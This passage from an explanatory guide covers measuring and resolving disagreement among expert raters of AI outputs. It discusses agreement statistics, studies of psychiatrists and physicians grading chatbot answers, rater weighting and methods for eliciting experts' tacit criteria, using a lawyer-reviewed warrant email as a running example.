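For scores with meaningful distances, such as rubric totals, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the outputs:

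ICC = V_outputs / (V_outputs + V_raters + V_rest)

V stands for variance, a measure of spread. V_raters is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is everything else, including inconsistency. This version, ICC(2,1), describes a single rater. ICC(2,k) describes the average of k raters and is higher.

The ICC also depends on how much the emails in the sample vary. If the variance is 1.0 between emails, 0.1 between lawyers and 0.4 for the rest, the ICC is 0.67. If the developer then tests the same lawyers only on fairly good emails, and the variance between emails falls to 0.2, the ICC drops to 0.29, even though the lawyers are no less careful.

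| Format | Statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Percentage agreement with Randolph's or Cohen's kappa | How often raters chose "equal" |
| Yes-or-no criterion | Cohen's kappa for two raters, nominal alpha for more | How many items each rater passed |
| Rating on a short scale | Ordinal alpha | Each rater's average |
| Rubric total or score out of 100 | ICC | The spread of scores |
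| Ranking | Share of pairs in the same order | The figure for random rankings |
| Marked errors | Kappa for each sentence, marked or not | How many sentences each rater marked |
| Critique or edit | Kappa, after someone lists the faults that each rater found | Whether a second person makes the same list |

Researchers often treat an alpha above 0.80 as good and one below 0.667 as too low for firm conclusions. Under a common guideline for the ICC, anything below 0.40 is poor. These thresholds are conventions, and agreement among experts often falls short of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, lists a kappa of 0.64 between attorneys who marked yes-or-no items on US legal research. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether medical answers stated particular claims. Alpha was 0.53 overall, but it was 0.75 for sepsis and 0.20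 for immunology, which had only 16 claims. A developer who saw only the overall figure would trust the immunology labels too much and the sepsis labels too little.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested expert agreement in a field where mistakes can cost lives. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, giving 360 responses.

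Three certified psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. The factors were severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and boundaries (how clearly the response set out the limits of an AI system). The psychiatrists had a written description of every score and had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

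The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight factors, with single-rater ICCs ranging from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of a diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. But the ICCs for harm may be low partly because the responses varied little. All three psychiatrists gave average harm scores of about 4 or more out of 5.

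According to the abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, but the detailed results show slightly more disagreement about responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The researchers measured how far the three scores lay from their average. The deviation was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest figure. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but these categories were near opposite ends of a list of ten, and the ends of any such list will differ somewhat by chance. There is good evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed widely on the most dangerous topics, but not that suicide was especially difficult.

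Much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was consistent. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while A used 3, 4 and 5. In interviews afterwards, C said a response earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

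In interviews, the psychiatrists showed similar differences in general outlook. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, since someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and never return. C was most concerned with the person's culture and circumstances, which the AI system usually has no information about. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from different but defensible clinical frameworks, not measurement error.

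Some of the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater consistently scores higher than another. If one rater gives ten emails a 4 each and another gives them all a 2, nominal alpha is −0.90, even though the raters never disagree about which email is better. C's nearly constant score of 2 has a similar effect. The paper also reports that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases.

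The harm scores are also hard to interpret. The paper's methods section describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but its results section treats C's high harm scores, 4.73 and 4.78, as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did. If the methods section is right, C saw less danger. The evidence that C had one strict, coherent outlook is therefore stronger for boundaries than for harm.

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, claiming only that certified experts can disagree this much after training. Three raters are enough to show that, but not to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. Each outlook has only one representative, so it's impossible to separate a school of thought from one person's habits. The researchers also chose the three for their different backgrounds, which probably widened the gaps, and interviewed them after seeing the scores.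 Nobody rated a response twice, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency.

### How many raters averaging would need

The usual response to disagreement is to hire more raters and average their scores. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n raters:

R = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Setting R to 0.8 and solving for n gives n = 4(1 − r)/r. From the psychiatrists' single-rater figures, the formula correctly predicts the three-rater figures the paper reports.

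| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 12 |
| Practical encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |

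Using ten psychiatrists per response would be expensive, and using 42 would be unrealistic for most projects. The calculation also assumes that the extra psychiatrists resemble the original three.

If the differences are noise, paying for more ratings does make the score more accurate, because one psychiatrist's lapse cancels another's. If they are principled, the average is still stable but doesn't correspond to anyone's standard. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists give a response a 4 because it refers the user to a professional, and 40% give it a 2 because it never says that it comes from an AI. The average is 3.2. A response that nearly everyone finds mediocre could also average 3.2, and a model trained on the averages would learn to treat the two alike. The average also depends on which psychiatrists are recruited. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 2.8.

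Averaging can also hide a strict rater's standard. C gave almost every response the same boundaries score, so including C lowers nearly every average by a similar amount and barely changes how the responses rank. A model trained on these averages would mostly learn A's and B's preferences about boundaries, even though C cared about the subject and could say exactly what was missing.

### Missing information and difficult texts

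In HealthBench, whether a physician is strict or lenient has little effect on whether a criterion counts as met. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in these judgments. The criterion explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

Borgohain and Mariathas describe that 81.8% as variation at the level of the individual case, but not all of it is disagreement. Some answers meet a criterion and others don't, and that difference counts toward the 81.8% even when all the physicians agree on which ones do. The rest is a mix of inconsistency and physicians reacting differently to particular answers.

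A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by source of uncertainty, which allowed a more direct test of what causes disagreement.

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Medical ambiguity had no detectable effect on agreement among physicians, perhaps because they can agree that a question is open and that a good answer should say so. When a user leaves out their age or medication, each physician may assume something different. If such omissions cause disagreement, developers can reduce it by supplying the missing facts, whereas they can't settle open questions in medicine.

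Missing information in a conversation explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody added the information to see whether agreement improved. Conversations with gaps may also be graded on more contentious criteria. Physicians disagreed most, on 30.0% of cases, in conversations about whether the model should ask for more context.

Some texts are hard for almost everyone. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all three doctoral students, classified political texts, such as speeches and loan conditions, using the same written rules as 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. They also recruited five specialists for two of the 14 tasks. Each specialist read 20 texts, half from those on which the models agreed most and half from those on which they disagreed most.

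The specialists agreed with each other 93.3% of the time on the texts that were clear to the models and 60.0% on the texts that divided the models. Since every question had two possible answers, 60% is not far above guessing. The students' agreement rates were the same to one decimal place. Crowd workers agreed with each other only 60.4% of the time even on the clear texts.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few specialists and texts, and choosing the clearest and most divisive texts made it larger than it would be across a normal sample. Still, the result suggests a cheap way to plan expert work. A developer could have several language models judge 1,000 warrant emails and send the ones they disagree on to three lawyers instead of one. A lawyer should still check some of the rest, because every model might accept the same wrong date.

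### Finding the cause

Suppose three lawyers judge 40 warrant emails as safe or unsafe to send and disagree on 12. The following checks help to show why.

1. **Compare each lawyer's rate of rejection.** If one rejects 20 emails and the others reject 9 and 10, that lawyer is probably applying a stricter standard. Show all three the same borderline email and ask what would need to change before they would send it.

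2. **Repeat some emails after two weeks.** Include contested and uncontested ones, and hide the earlier verdicts. If lawyers contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other on the same emails, inconsistency could account for all the disagreement, and more judgements will help. If they stand by their own verdicts but still differ, more judgements won't remove the difference. Borgohain and Mariathas mention pathologists who matched their own earlier readings of borderline breast biopsies only 53% of the time, so self-contradiction can be a large part of expert disagreement.

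3. **Supply missing documents.** One lawyer may have assumed that the sale would go ahead and another that it might collapse. If both read the sale agreement and the disagreement disappears, it was about facts.

4. **Ask for reasons.** "I didn't notice the sale clause" is an error. "I thought you were asking about grammar" points to a bad question. "An email should never give a date without telling the client to call us" is a professional standard, and another lawyer may reasonably reject it.

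The answers suggest what to do next, and different emails may need different remedies.

### Clarifying the task

When the question is unclear, rewriting it is usually the easiest fix. In one task that Nakamura's team studied, the three students' first classifications of the texts had an alpha of about 0.27. The students then wrote clearer definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. When they classified the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64.

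The students had written the new rules and seen the texts before, which probably helped. But most of the newer language models, which had only the written rules, also agreed with the students more closely. Two small, older models did worse, apparently because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

The boundaries factor could benefit from being split in the same way. One question would be whether the response says that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check and on which A and C would almost certainly agree. The other would be whether a response ought to say so, which is a matter of policy. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would resolve their psychiatrists' disagreement, and they are probably right about the policy question. Splitting the factor would at least keep people from mistaking a disagreement about policy for one about what the response says.

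Clearer rules can also increase agreement without improving judgement. A developer could raise agreement by telling lawyers to mark every doubtful email as safe, but the labels would be worse. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made automated graders agree more with each other but not with people. After rewriting a question, the developer should therefore repeat the test with planted errors and replace the earlier ratings, because those raters answered a different question.

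### Reconciling after independent rating

If the disagreement comes from oversights, raters can discuss their verdicts after recording them separately. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), the paper's two authors independently scored 4,134 responses to people seeking advice. Whenever their scores on any dimension differed by two points or more, they reread the case, exchanged scores and written reasons, and agreed on a final score, which could be one of the originals or a new one. They didn't discuss one-point gaps but monitored them for signs of bias.

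*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system at the evaluation company Forum AI. A senior expert settles individual disagreements. If raters keep disagreeing about the same standard, the company rewrites it. If experts hold different but reasonable views, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Two experts who applied the finished standards for political neutrality reached an alpha of 0.72. The paper doesn't report alpha from before the standards were developed, so it's unclear how much this process improved agreement.

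Reconciliation works well when someone can point to a fact, such as the sale clause. The amount of discussion needed depends on how often raters disagree. The legal experts in *LexPilot* disagreed on about one judgement in 25 and settled those by discussion, but raters who agreed as little as the psychiatrists would have to discuss a large share of the responses. A final score also doesn't show that anyone disagreed, so developers should keep the original verdicts and calculate agreement from those. Agreement after discussion is close to perfect by design.

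Jafari and colleagues object that reconciliation assumes there is a right answer. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." There is no such test for how warm the greeting should be, though there is something close to one for the warrant's expiry date.

### Weighting raters by skill

A majority vote counts a specialist and a careless rater equally. The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates each rater's error rates and weights their votes accordingly. It works in a loop:

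1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each label when the provisional answer is "safe" and when it is "unsafe".
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is safe.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

If two labels are equally likely, each rater is equally accurate on both, and raters' errors are independent, the vote of a rater who is right with probability q should get a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)). A lawyer who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a lay reader who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If the lawyer calls an email unsafe and two lay readers call it safe, the lawyer's vote outweighs theirs, and the probability that the email is unsafe is about 89%.

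That assumption fails in the warrant example. If nine lay readers all miss the sale clause and one lawyer catches it every time, the method will rate the lawyer as unreliable because it starts from the majority's answers. A developer can prevent this by estimating each reader's skill from emails with known errors instead of from agreement with the group.

Skill can also vary by topic, so that the best rater for one question is a poor choice for another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated this with four artificial raters, each reliable in a different area. Their model adds a reliability term, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

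P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the true rewards. When they differ by 1.10, a rater with a β of 3 picks the better output 96% of the time, one with a β of 1 picks it 75% of the time, and one with a β of 0 picks at random.

The researchers then trained simulated robots on comparisons, and asked either a random rater or the most reliable one for each question. On a walking task, the average final reward was 259 with random raters and 890 with the most reliable ones. On a pole-balancing task, the averages were 396 and 756, but this difference is less certain because results varied so much across the five runs. The simulation gave the algorithm each rater's reliability in advance. With real people, a developer would have to estimate it, and the gain would be smaller.

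*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* makes a similar adjustment to the Bradley-Terry model, based on how well an annotator is expected to judge each comparison. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

Weighting helps only if raters differ in skill. In HealthBench, discarding the votes of seven unusually inconsistent or extreme physicians reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Weighting is also unsuitable for disagreements like the one over boundaries, because it would count a difference in values as error and treat whichever psychiatrist was outnumbered as less competent.

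### Keeping the disagreement in the label

When experts disagree for good reasons, the developer can store all their verdicts instead of a single answer. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their framework before they begin, so that each score is recorded with the standard behind it. A crisis line that wants every response to disclose that it comes from an AI could then rely on psychiatrists who share C's view. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't choose so easily, because they don't know whether the next user will be in danger or just curious.

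For training, the developer can use the proportion of votes as the target. If six of ten lawyers prefer the first draft, the target is 0.6, which works with the graded loss from Liu and colleagues without modification. For testing, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. Suppose 150 of 200 warrant emails are clearly safe, 20 are clearly unsafe, and 30 still divide the lawyers after careful review. The share of unsafe emails is then between 10% and 25%. If a new version of the system has a range of 2% to 6%, it's better by any lawyer's standard. If its range is 8% to 20%, which version is better could depend on whose standard the developer adopts.

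The case for this approach rests mostly on argument. Jafari and colleagues didn't train a model, so their study doesn't show that keeping psychiatrists' disagreements leads to safer responses than averaging them. The approach also needs enough raters to measure the proportions. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases have only two physicians. If 90% of all physicians would mark a criterion as met, two of them will disagree 18% of the time, so one disagreement is weak evidence of how divided the profession is.

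Even when the disagreement is stored, someone still has to decide what the system should do. Jafari and colleagues suggest more cautious behaviour or human review for cases with wide disagreement. For the warrant email, a lawyer could check any draft in a contested category before it goes out. If that takes too much time, the firm has to choose a standard, and it should record which lawyers disagreed and why.

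## Drawing out what experts cannot put into words

Asking lawyers why they disagree about the warrant email helps only if they know their own reasons. A lawyer may sense that a draft is wrong and reject it before working out what the problem is. If the developer then asks for a reason, the lawyer will usually give one, but it may not be the actual reason for the rejection.

### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell," and he called such knowledge tacit. His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how and may even be completely wrong about how they do it. Similarly, a witness may fail to recognise someone's face in a photograph and still pick that person out at an identification parade. Medical students can read about symptoms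 in a textbook, but they learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, with a teacher's guidance.

If experts recognise more than they can describe, a developer will learn more by showing them drafts than by asking for their principles. Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge also suggests when to ask for reasons. He thought that people rely on details while attending to the whole, and that focusing on the details disrupts their performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. But he also thought that examining the details could deepen people's understanding if they then returned to the whole. So the developer should get the lawyer's overall verdict on an email before asking about particular sentences, and ask for a new one afterwards.

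The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* separates three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort to get it out of them. A lawyer's habit of looking for events that end a warrant early is probably relational. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, like balancing on a bicycle, and matters little for judging emails. Collective tacit knowledge depends on a group's customs, which change with the context, so people learn it by taking part. A sense of how frankly a firm should write to a nervous client may be collective.

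### Unasked, misreported and unstatable rules

A rubric can miss part of an expert's judgement simply because nobody asked the expert about it. The warrant rubric didn't cover the share price, a criterion any lawyer could have supplied in seconds.

An expert can also sincerely state one rule and judge by another. Polanyi describes experiments from around 1950 in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants began to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper is a standard reference for this gap between the rules people say they follow and the rules they act on.

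Finally, an expert may have no rule to offer. For example, a lawyer might reject certain emails as "not how we'd put it", and colleagues might reject the same ones, though none of them can write a criterion that identifies those emails.

| Situation | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for the rule | The lawyer states it as soon as a draft breaks it, and it predicts later choices | Add it to the rubric |
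| The lawyer states a rule but uses another | The stated rule fails to predict choices, and a different one succeeds | Show the lawyer the mismatch and ask which rule should count |
| The lawyer can't state the rule | Choices are repeatable and colleagues share them, but no criterion predicts them | Keep collecting choices |

When an expert's choices conflict with their stated rule, the choices may be wrong rather than the rule. Lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to prefer longer drafts. If a lawyer who claims to judge by accuracy turns out to favour length, and is embarrassed to learn it, accuracy is the better standard.

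### Programs, written criteria and a model trained on choices

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how fully written criteria can capture people's preferences. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, creative writing and humour. The judgements were already public and included patent decisions, conference prizes and readers' votes on stories. The researchers turned them into 42 prediction tasks.

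The method has six main steps:

1. Use four automatic methods to search the texts and judgements for features that might separate preferred texts from the rest.
2. Express each feature both as a computer program and as a written criterion that a language model applies after reading the text. For a proposed change to some code, a program can count the tests that the change fixes, while a written criterion can ask whether the author explains what changed and why.
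3. Train one model to predict preferences from the programs' results alone, and another from the programs and written criteria together.
4. Train a third model, the full model, directly on the texts and people's choices, with the criterion scores as extra information.
5. Remove or correct for clues that have nothing to do with quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story.
6. Compare the models on texts that none of them has seen.

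The researchers score each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that stated criteria capture is then:

share = (AUC of the criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria model reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria model therefore achieved 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's improvement above 0.5. The researchers call the remaining 43% the articulability gap.

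| Field or task | Share captured by programs and written criteria |
|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics, journalism and law, as whole fields | At least 85% |
| Humour, creative writing and peer review, as whole fields | 61–85% |
| Individual coding tasks | As low as 72% |
| Individual mathematics tasks | As low as 74% |
| Research papers: prizes, acceptance, citations | 64%, 61%, 58% |
| Stories: best-of lists, readers' votes | 100%, 57% |

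Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%, depending on the task. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, predicted acceptance better, with an AUC of about 0.65.

Finding more criteria would probably not have closed the gap. For the Reddit stories, the researchers increased the number from 8 to 144, which raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that an endless search would reach only 0.668. Better graders would have added at most 0.031 on any task, and more complex ways of combining the criteria didn't help. Correcting for irrelevant clues lowered the full model's AUC on the stories by about 0.05, so part of its original lead had nothing to do with quality, but Spangher and colleagues still put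 the gap on this task at 34–43%.

The gap also matters for choosing a winner. When the criteria model and the full model picked different papers from the same group, the full model's pick was the actual winner by citation count 4.4 times as often as the criteria model's. For stories, judged by votes, it was the winner 1.5 times as often.

Two people then read texts that the full model had rated highly and the criteria model had rated poorly. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but found these qualities hard to define further. Criteria may miss novelty partly because a grader applying one reads a single text and has to guess whether its idea is new, while the full model had trained on thousands of other texts from the same field.

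Gaps were smallest for prizes and editors' selections and largest for public votes. They tended to grow with the number of people judging, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge. The researchers also cite a study in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced their disagreement, but adding rules did not.

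None of this shows that people couldn't have stated their reasons. Nobody asked the voters, so the gap could include rules they would have been able to explain. Spangher and colleagues say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. No specialist wrote a rubric for the study either, and a good specialist rubric might have captured more.

Public choices also differ from commissioned ratings. Citations partly measure attention, and a project may reject good code because it has other priorities. A lawyer who judges warrant emails for a developer is answering a specific question and checking a document, so the size of the gap in that case is unknown. The closest comparison is the results for prizes and editors' selections, which are encouraging for rubrics, although those selections were often hard for any of the models to predict.

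### Nine experts describe their own criteria

A more direct test is to ask experts for their criteria and see whether these help a model predict their scores. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts first read business proposals generated from patents and scored them on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background and criteria for each quality, and explained their scores for several example proposals.

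The researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, reproduce each expert's scores. They used model editing, which changes a small part of a model to insert particular knowledge, with a few scored proposals as examples. When the model also had the expert's background, it matched 20–39% of that expert's scores exactly. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one, an average loss of about 3 percentage points. Adding the experts' explanations of example scores as well brought the average loss to about 5 points.

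The experts may have judged by something they couldn't describe. The questionnaire came after the scoring, so they may instead have given reasons that occurred to them only later, or their standards may have changed. When the researchers asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The paper doesn't give the number of rescored cases, and as few as eight could produce those percentages.

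The problem may also lie in the model. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change facts, rather than to teach a model a long account of how someone weighs innovation. For one expert, ordinary fine-tuning on the scores matched 45.9% of new scores, compared with 20.3% for editing with background information. A larger model given the criteria in its prompt might have used them better, but Lin and colleagues didn't test that. Results changed for eight experts. If criteria had made no difference, at least seven of those changes would have been in the same direction about 7% of the time, so even the main pattern could be due to chance.

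The results for individual qualities are also hard to explain. Average accuracy was 36% for technical validity and 34% for market size, but 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that the easier qualities depend on what is in the proposal and the harder ones on outside knowledge. That doesn't fit market size very well, since a proposal can claim a market of any size. They also list market size, elsewhere in the paper, among the qualities that need outside knowledge.

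Other experiments have found written criteria useful. For example, physicians' rubrics improved training in the study by Gunjal and colleagues. Lin's result is therefore a reason to test experts' criteria before using them, but not to stop asking for them. A better experiment would collect an expert's criteria immediately before and after scoring, then test whether another expert could use them to predict the first expert's scores. If the second expert could do this but the model couldn't, the problem would lie in the model.

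### Interviewing an expert about real drafts

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for finding out what skilled people notice and decide while they work. Goldfarb and colleagues adapted it to AI outputs over several hundred hours of interviews. They asked experts about actual outputs instead of abstract principles, then probed the cues, comparisons and counterfactuals behind each judgement. For the warrant email, an interview on these lines could go as follows:

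1. **Choose the drafts.** Pick six, including one that the lawyer would certainly send, one they would certainly reject and several borderline ones. If the developer asks what makes a good email, the lawyer will probably say "accuracy and clarity", which the rubric already covers.

2. **Get a verdict first.** Have the lawyer decide whether to send each draft, without giving reasons.

3. **Ask for the cues.** "Where did you first hesitate?" and "What did you check next?" are better questions than "Why is this bad?", because the lawyer can answer them by retracing the work. The answers might show that the lawyer reads the expiry clause, looks for events that could end the warrant early and only then reads the draft's date.

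4. **Compare two drafts.** Put an accepted draft beside a rejected one and ask what separates them. Pairs that the rubric scores equally are the most useful, because any firm preference must come from something it leaves out.

5. **Ask what would change the verdict.** For a rejected draft, ask for the smallest change that would make it fit to send. For an accepted one, ask what the lawyer could remove before they would refuse to send it.

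6. **Repeat the interview with other lawyers, separately.** Look for reasons that recur, and keep a record of any that only one lawyer gives. Goldfarb and colleagues compare experts for the same purpose, so that one person's opinions don't become everyone's standard.

7. **Write the rule with examples.** Give one draft that passes and one that fails, and say what to remove or substitute to test a doubtful case.

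This process can find rules that an expert would not have thought to mention. Goldfarb's experts, who were developing standards for political neutrality, came to agree that the right standard depends on the user's request. If a user asks for the best case for one side, a one-sided answer counts as neutral and a refusal is a failure. Asking them a general question such as "What is neutrality?" could easily have led to the opposite rule, that every answer must present both sides.

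### Who benefits from the Forum AI results

Goldfarb and colleagues have a commercial interest in this method. All five list Forum AI as an affiliation, and Robbie Goldfarb co-founded the company. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Forum AI charges a monthly fee for evaluating AI systems and raised $3 million, partly from the venture fund of the AI company Perplexity. Some of Forum AI's experts are paid, and others own shares in Forum AI.

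Their paper reports good agreement on whether chatbots cite suitable sources. Two experts who hadn't helped write the standards sorted sources into six types with an alpha of 0.83, and flagged state-controlled outlets with an alpha of 0.69. An automated grader then matched the experts' final labels with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.97. (F1 combines how many of the grader's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

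The paper's strongest claim comes from comparing its expert-guided grader with graders that had no expert guidance. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each wrote a rubric for source quality from a short description and examples. The expert-guided grader agreed with the experts about which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' graders.

But the unguided agents never received the experts' labels or definitions, and they had only one round of revision. They had no way to learn that the experts' definition of a bad source included commercial content and sources writing outside their core competence. The comparison therefore shows that a grader does better when it has the standard, but not that the interviews revealed anything tacit or were worth several hundred hours. To show that, the researchers would need to give another grader the same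 expert labels without the standards from the interviews. They say they plan to test what the expert input contributes.

In May 2026, Forum AI used its own expert-informed grader to study four leading chatbots. It reported that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. It also found factual errors in nearly 36% of those answers, although the paper by Goldfarb and colleagues leaves the validation of factual accuracy to later work. Forum AI sells evaluations, so it benefits when chatbots appear to need them. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them because Forum AI keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training on them.

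### Two warrant emails that score the same

Suppose the warrant email system has improved. Two new drafts both say that the warrant ends when the sale closes or on 30 June 2029, whichever comes first. Draft A adds, "The sale will close in March 2027." Draft B adds, "The buyer expects to close in March 2027, but this could change." Draft B is also slightly longer and has a warmer greeting. Both get full marks on the rubric, but the lawyer firmly prefers draft B and says it has "a more careful tone".

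To check that explanation, the developer can make several copies of draft A, change one feature in each to match draft B, and have the lawyer compare each copy with draft B. If a feature caused the lawyer's preference, the preference should disappear in the copy where that feature was changed. The results here are invented.

| Change to draft A | Lawyer's choice |
|---|---|
| Warmer greeting | Draft B |
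| Softer wording, but still "will close in March 2027" | Draft B |
| An extra sentence that adds no information | Draft B |
| "Expects to close in March 2027, but this could change" | No preference |

The important difference is that draft A presents an estimate as a fact. The developer should also try the reverse, adding "will close in March 2027" to draft B to see whether the lawyer likes it less. Mixing these pairs with unrelated ones makes it harder for the lawyer to guess what the developer is testing.

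After seeing the results, the lawyer may well say, "Of course. You never promise a client a closing date." The lawyer could have stated this rule all along, but needed the right comparison to think of it. The new criterion in the rubric is "Presents the expected closing date as an estimate that may change."

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. A blunt sentence might be fine in a long email that explains the sale, but alarming in a two-line one. If no single change removes the preference, the developer can change two features at once. Polanyi warned that a clue looks different once someone isolates it, so the final check should use complete emails that the lawyer would recognise as normal work.

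### Testing the new criterion on unseen pairs

A criterion that explains one of the lawyer's choices may not explain the next, so the developer should test it on 20 new pairs of drafts about other warrants. In each pair, only one draft should meet the new criterion, and the old rubric should score both equally. In half the pairs, the draft that meets the criterion should be the shorter one, so that a preference for longer drafts can't explain the lawyer's choices. The lawyer then chooses a draft from each pair without seeing the criterion.

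If the criterion is irrelevant, the lawyer should pick the draft that meets it about 10 times out of 20. If they pick it 15 times, the criterion is probably relevant to their choices, because a result at least that high would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If a second lawyer's choices split 10–10, the criterion may be the first lawyer's personal standard, and the firm has to decide whether to adopt it.

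With several hundred comparisons, the developer can look for criteria in the choices themselves, without an interview. The 1970 formulas for clinicians came from their diagnoses in this way. Spangher's team automated a similar search for written criteria, and a developer could adapt it:

1. Set aside some of the client questions, with all their drafts, for the final test. If drafts answering the same question appear in both the search and the test, the criteria may look better than they are.
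2. Show a language model some of the remaining pairs with the lawyers' choices, and ask what might separate the winners from the losers.
3. Score all the remaining drafts on each suggested criterion, and keep the criteria that help to predict the choices.
4. Show the model the pairs that the criteria still get wrong, and ask for more suggestions. Stop when a new round adds no more than chance would.
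5. Have a lawyer remove criteria that make no professional sense, such as one that rewards longer greetings.
6. Test the surviving criteria once on the pairs set aside at the start.

The final test is essential because a long search will find criteria that match the choices only by chance. A useless criterion has about a 2% chance of matching at least 15 of 20 choices. If the developer tries 30 unrelated useless criteria on the same 20 pairs, there is about a 47% chance that at least one will match 15 or more.

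Sometimes the lawyers will make the same choices again and their colleagues will agree, but no criterion will predict those choices. The developer can then train a reward model directly on the comparisons, as Spangher and colleagues did with their full model. The reward model may learn the lawyers' unstated standard or their liking for long emails. Scoring the altered copies of drafts A and B with it will help show which it learned.

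## Passing expert judgement to non-experts and automated graders

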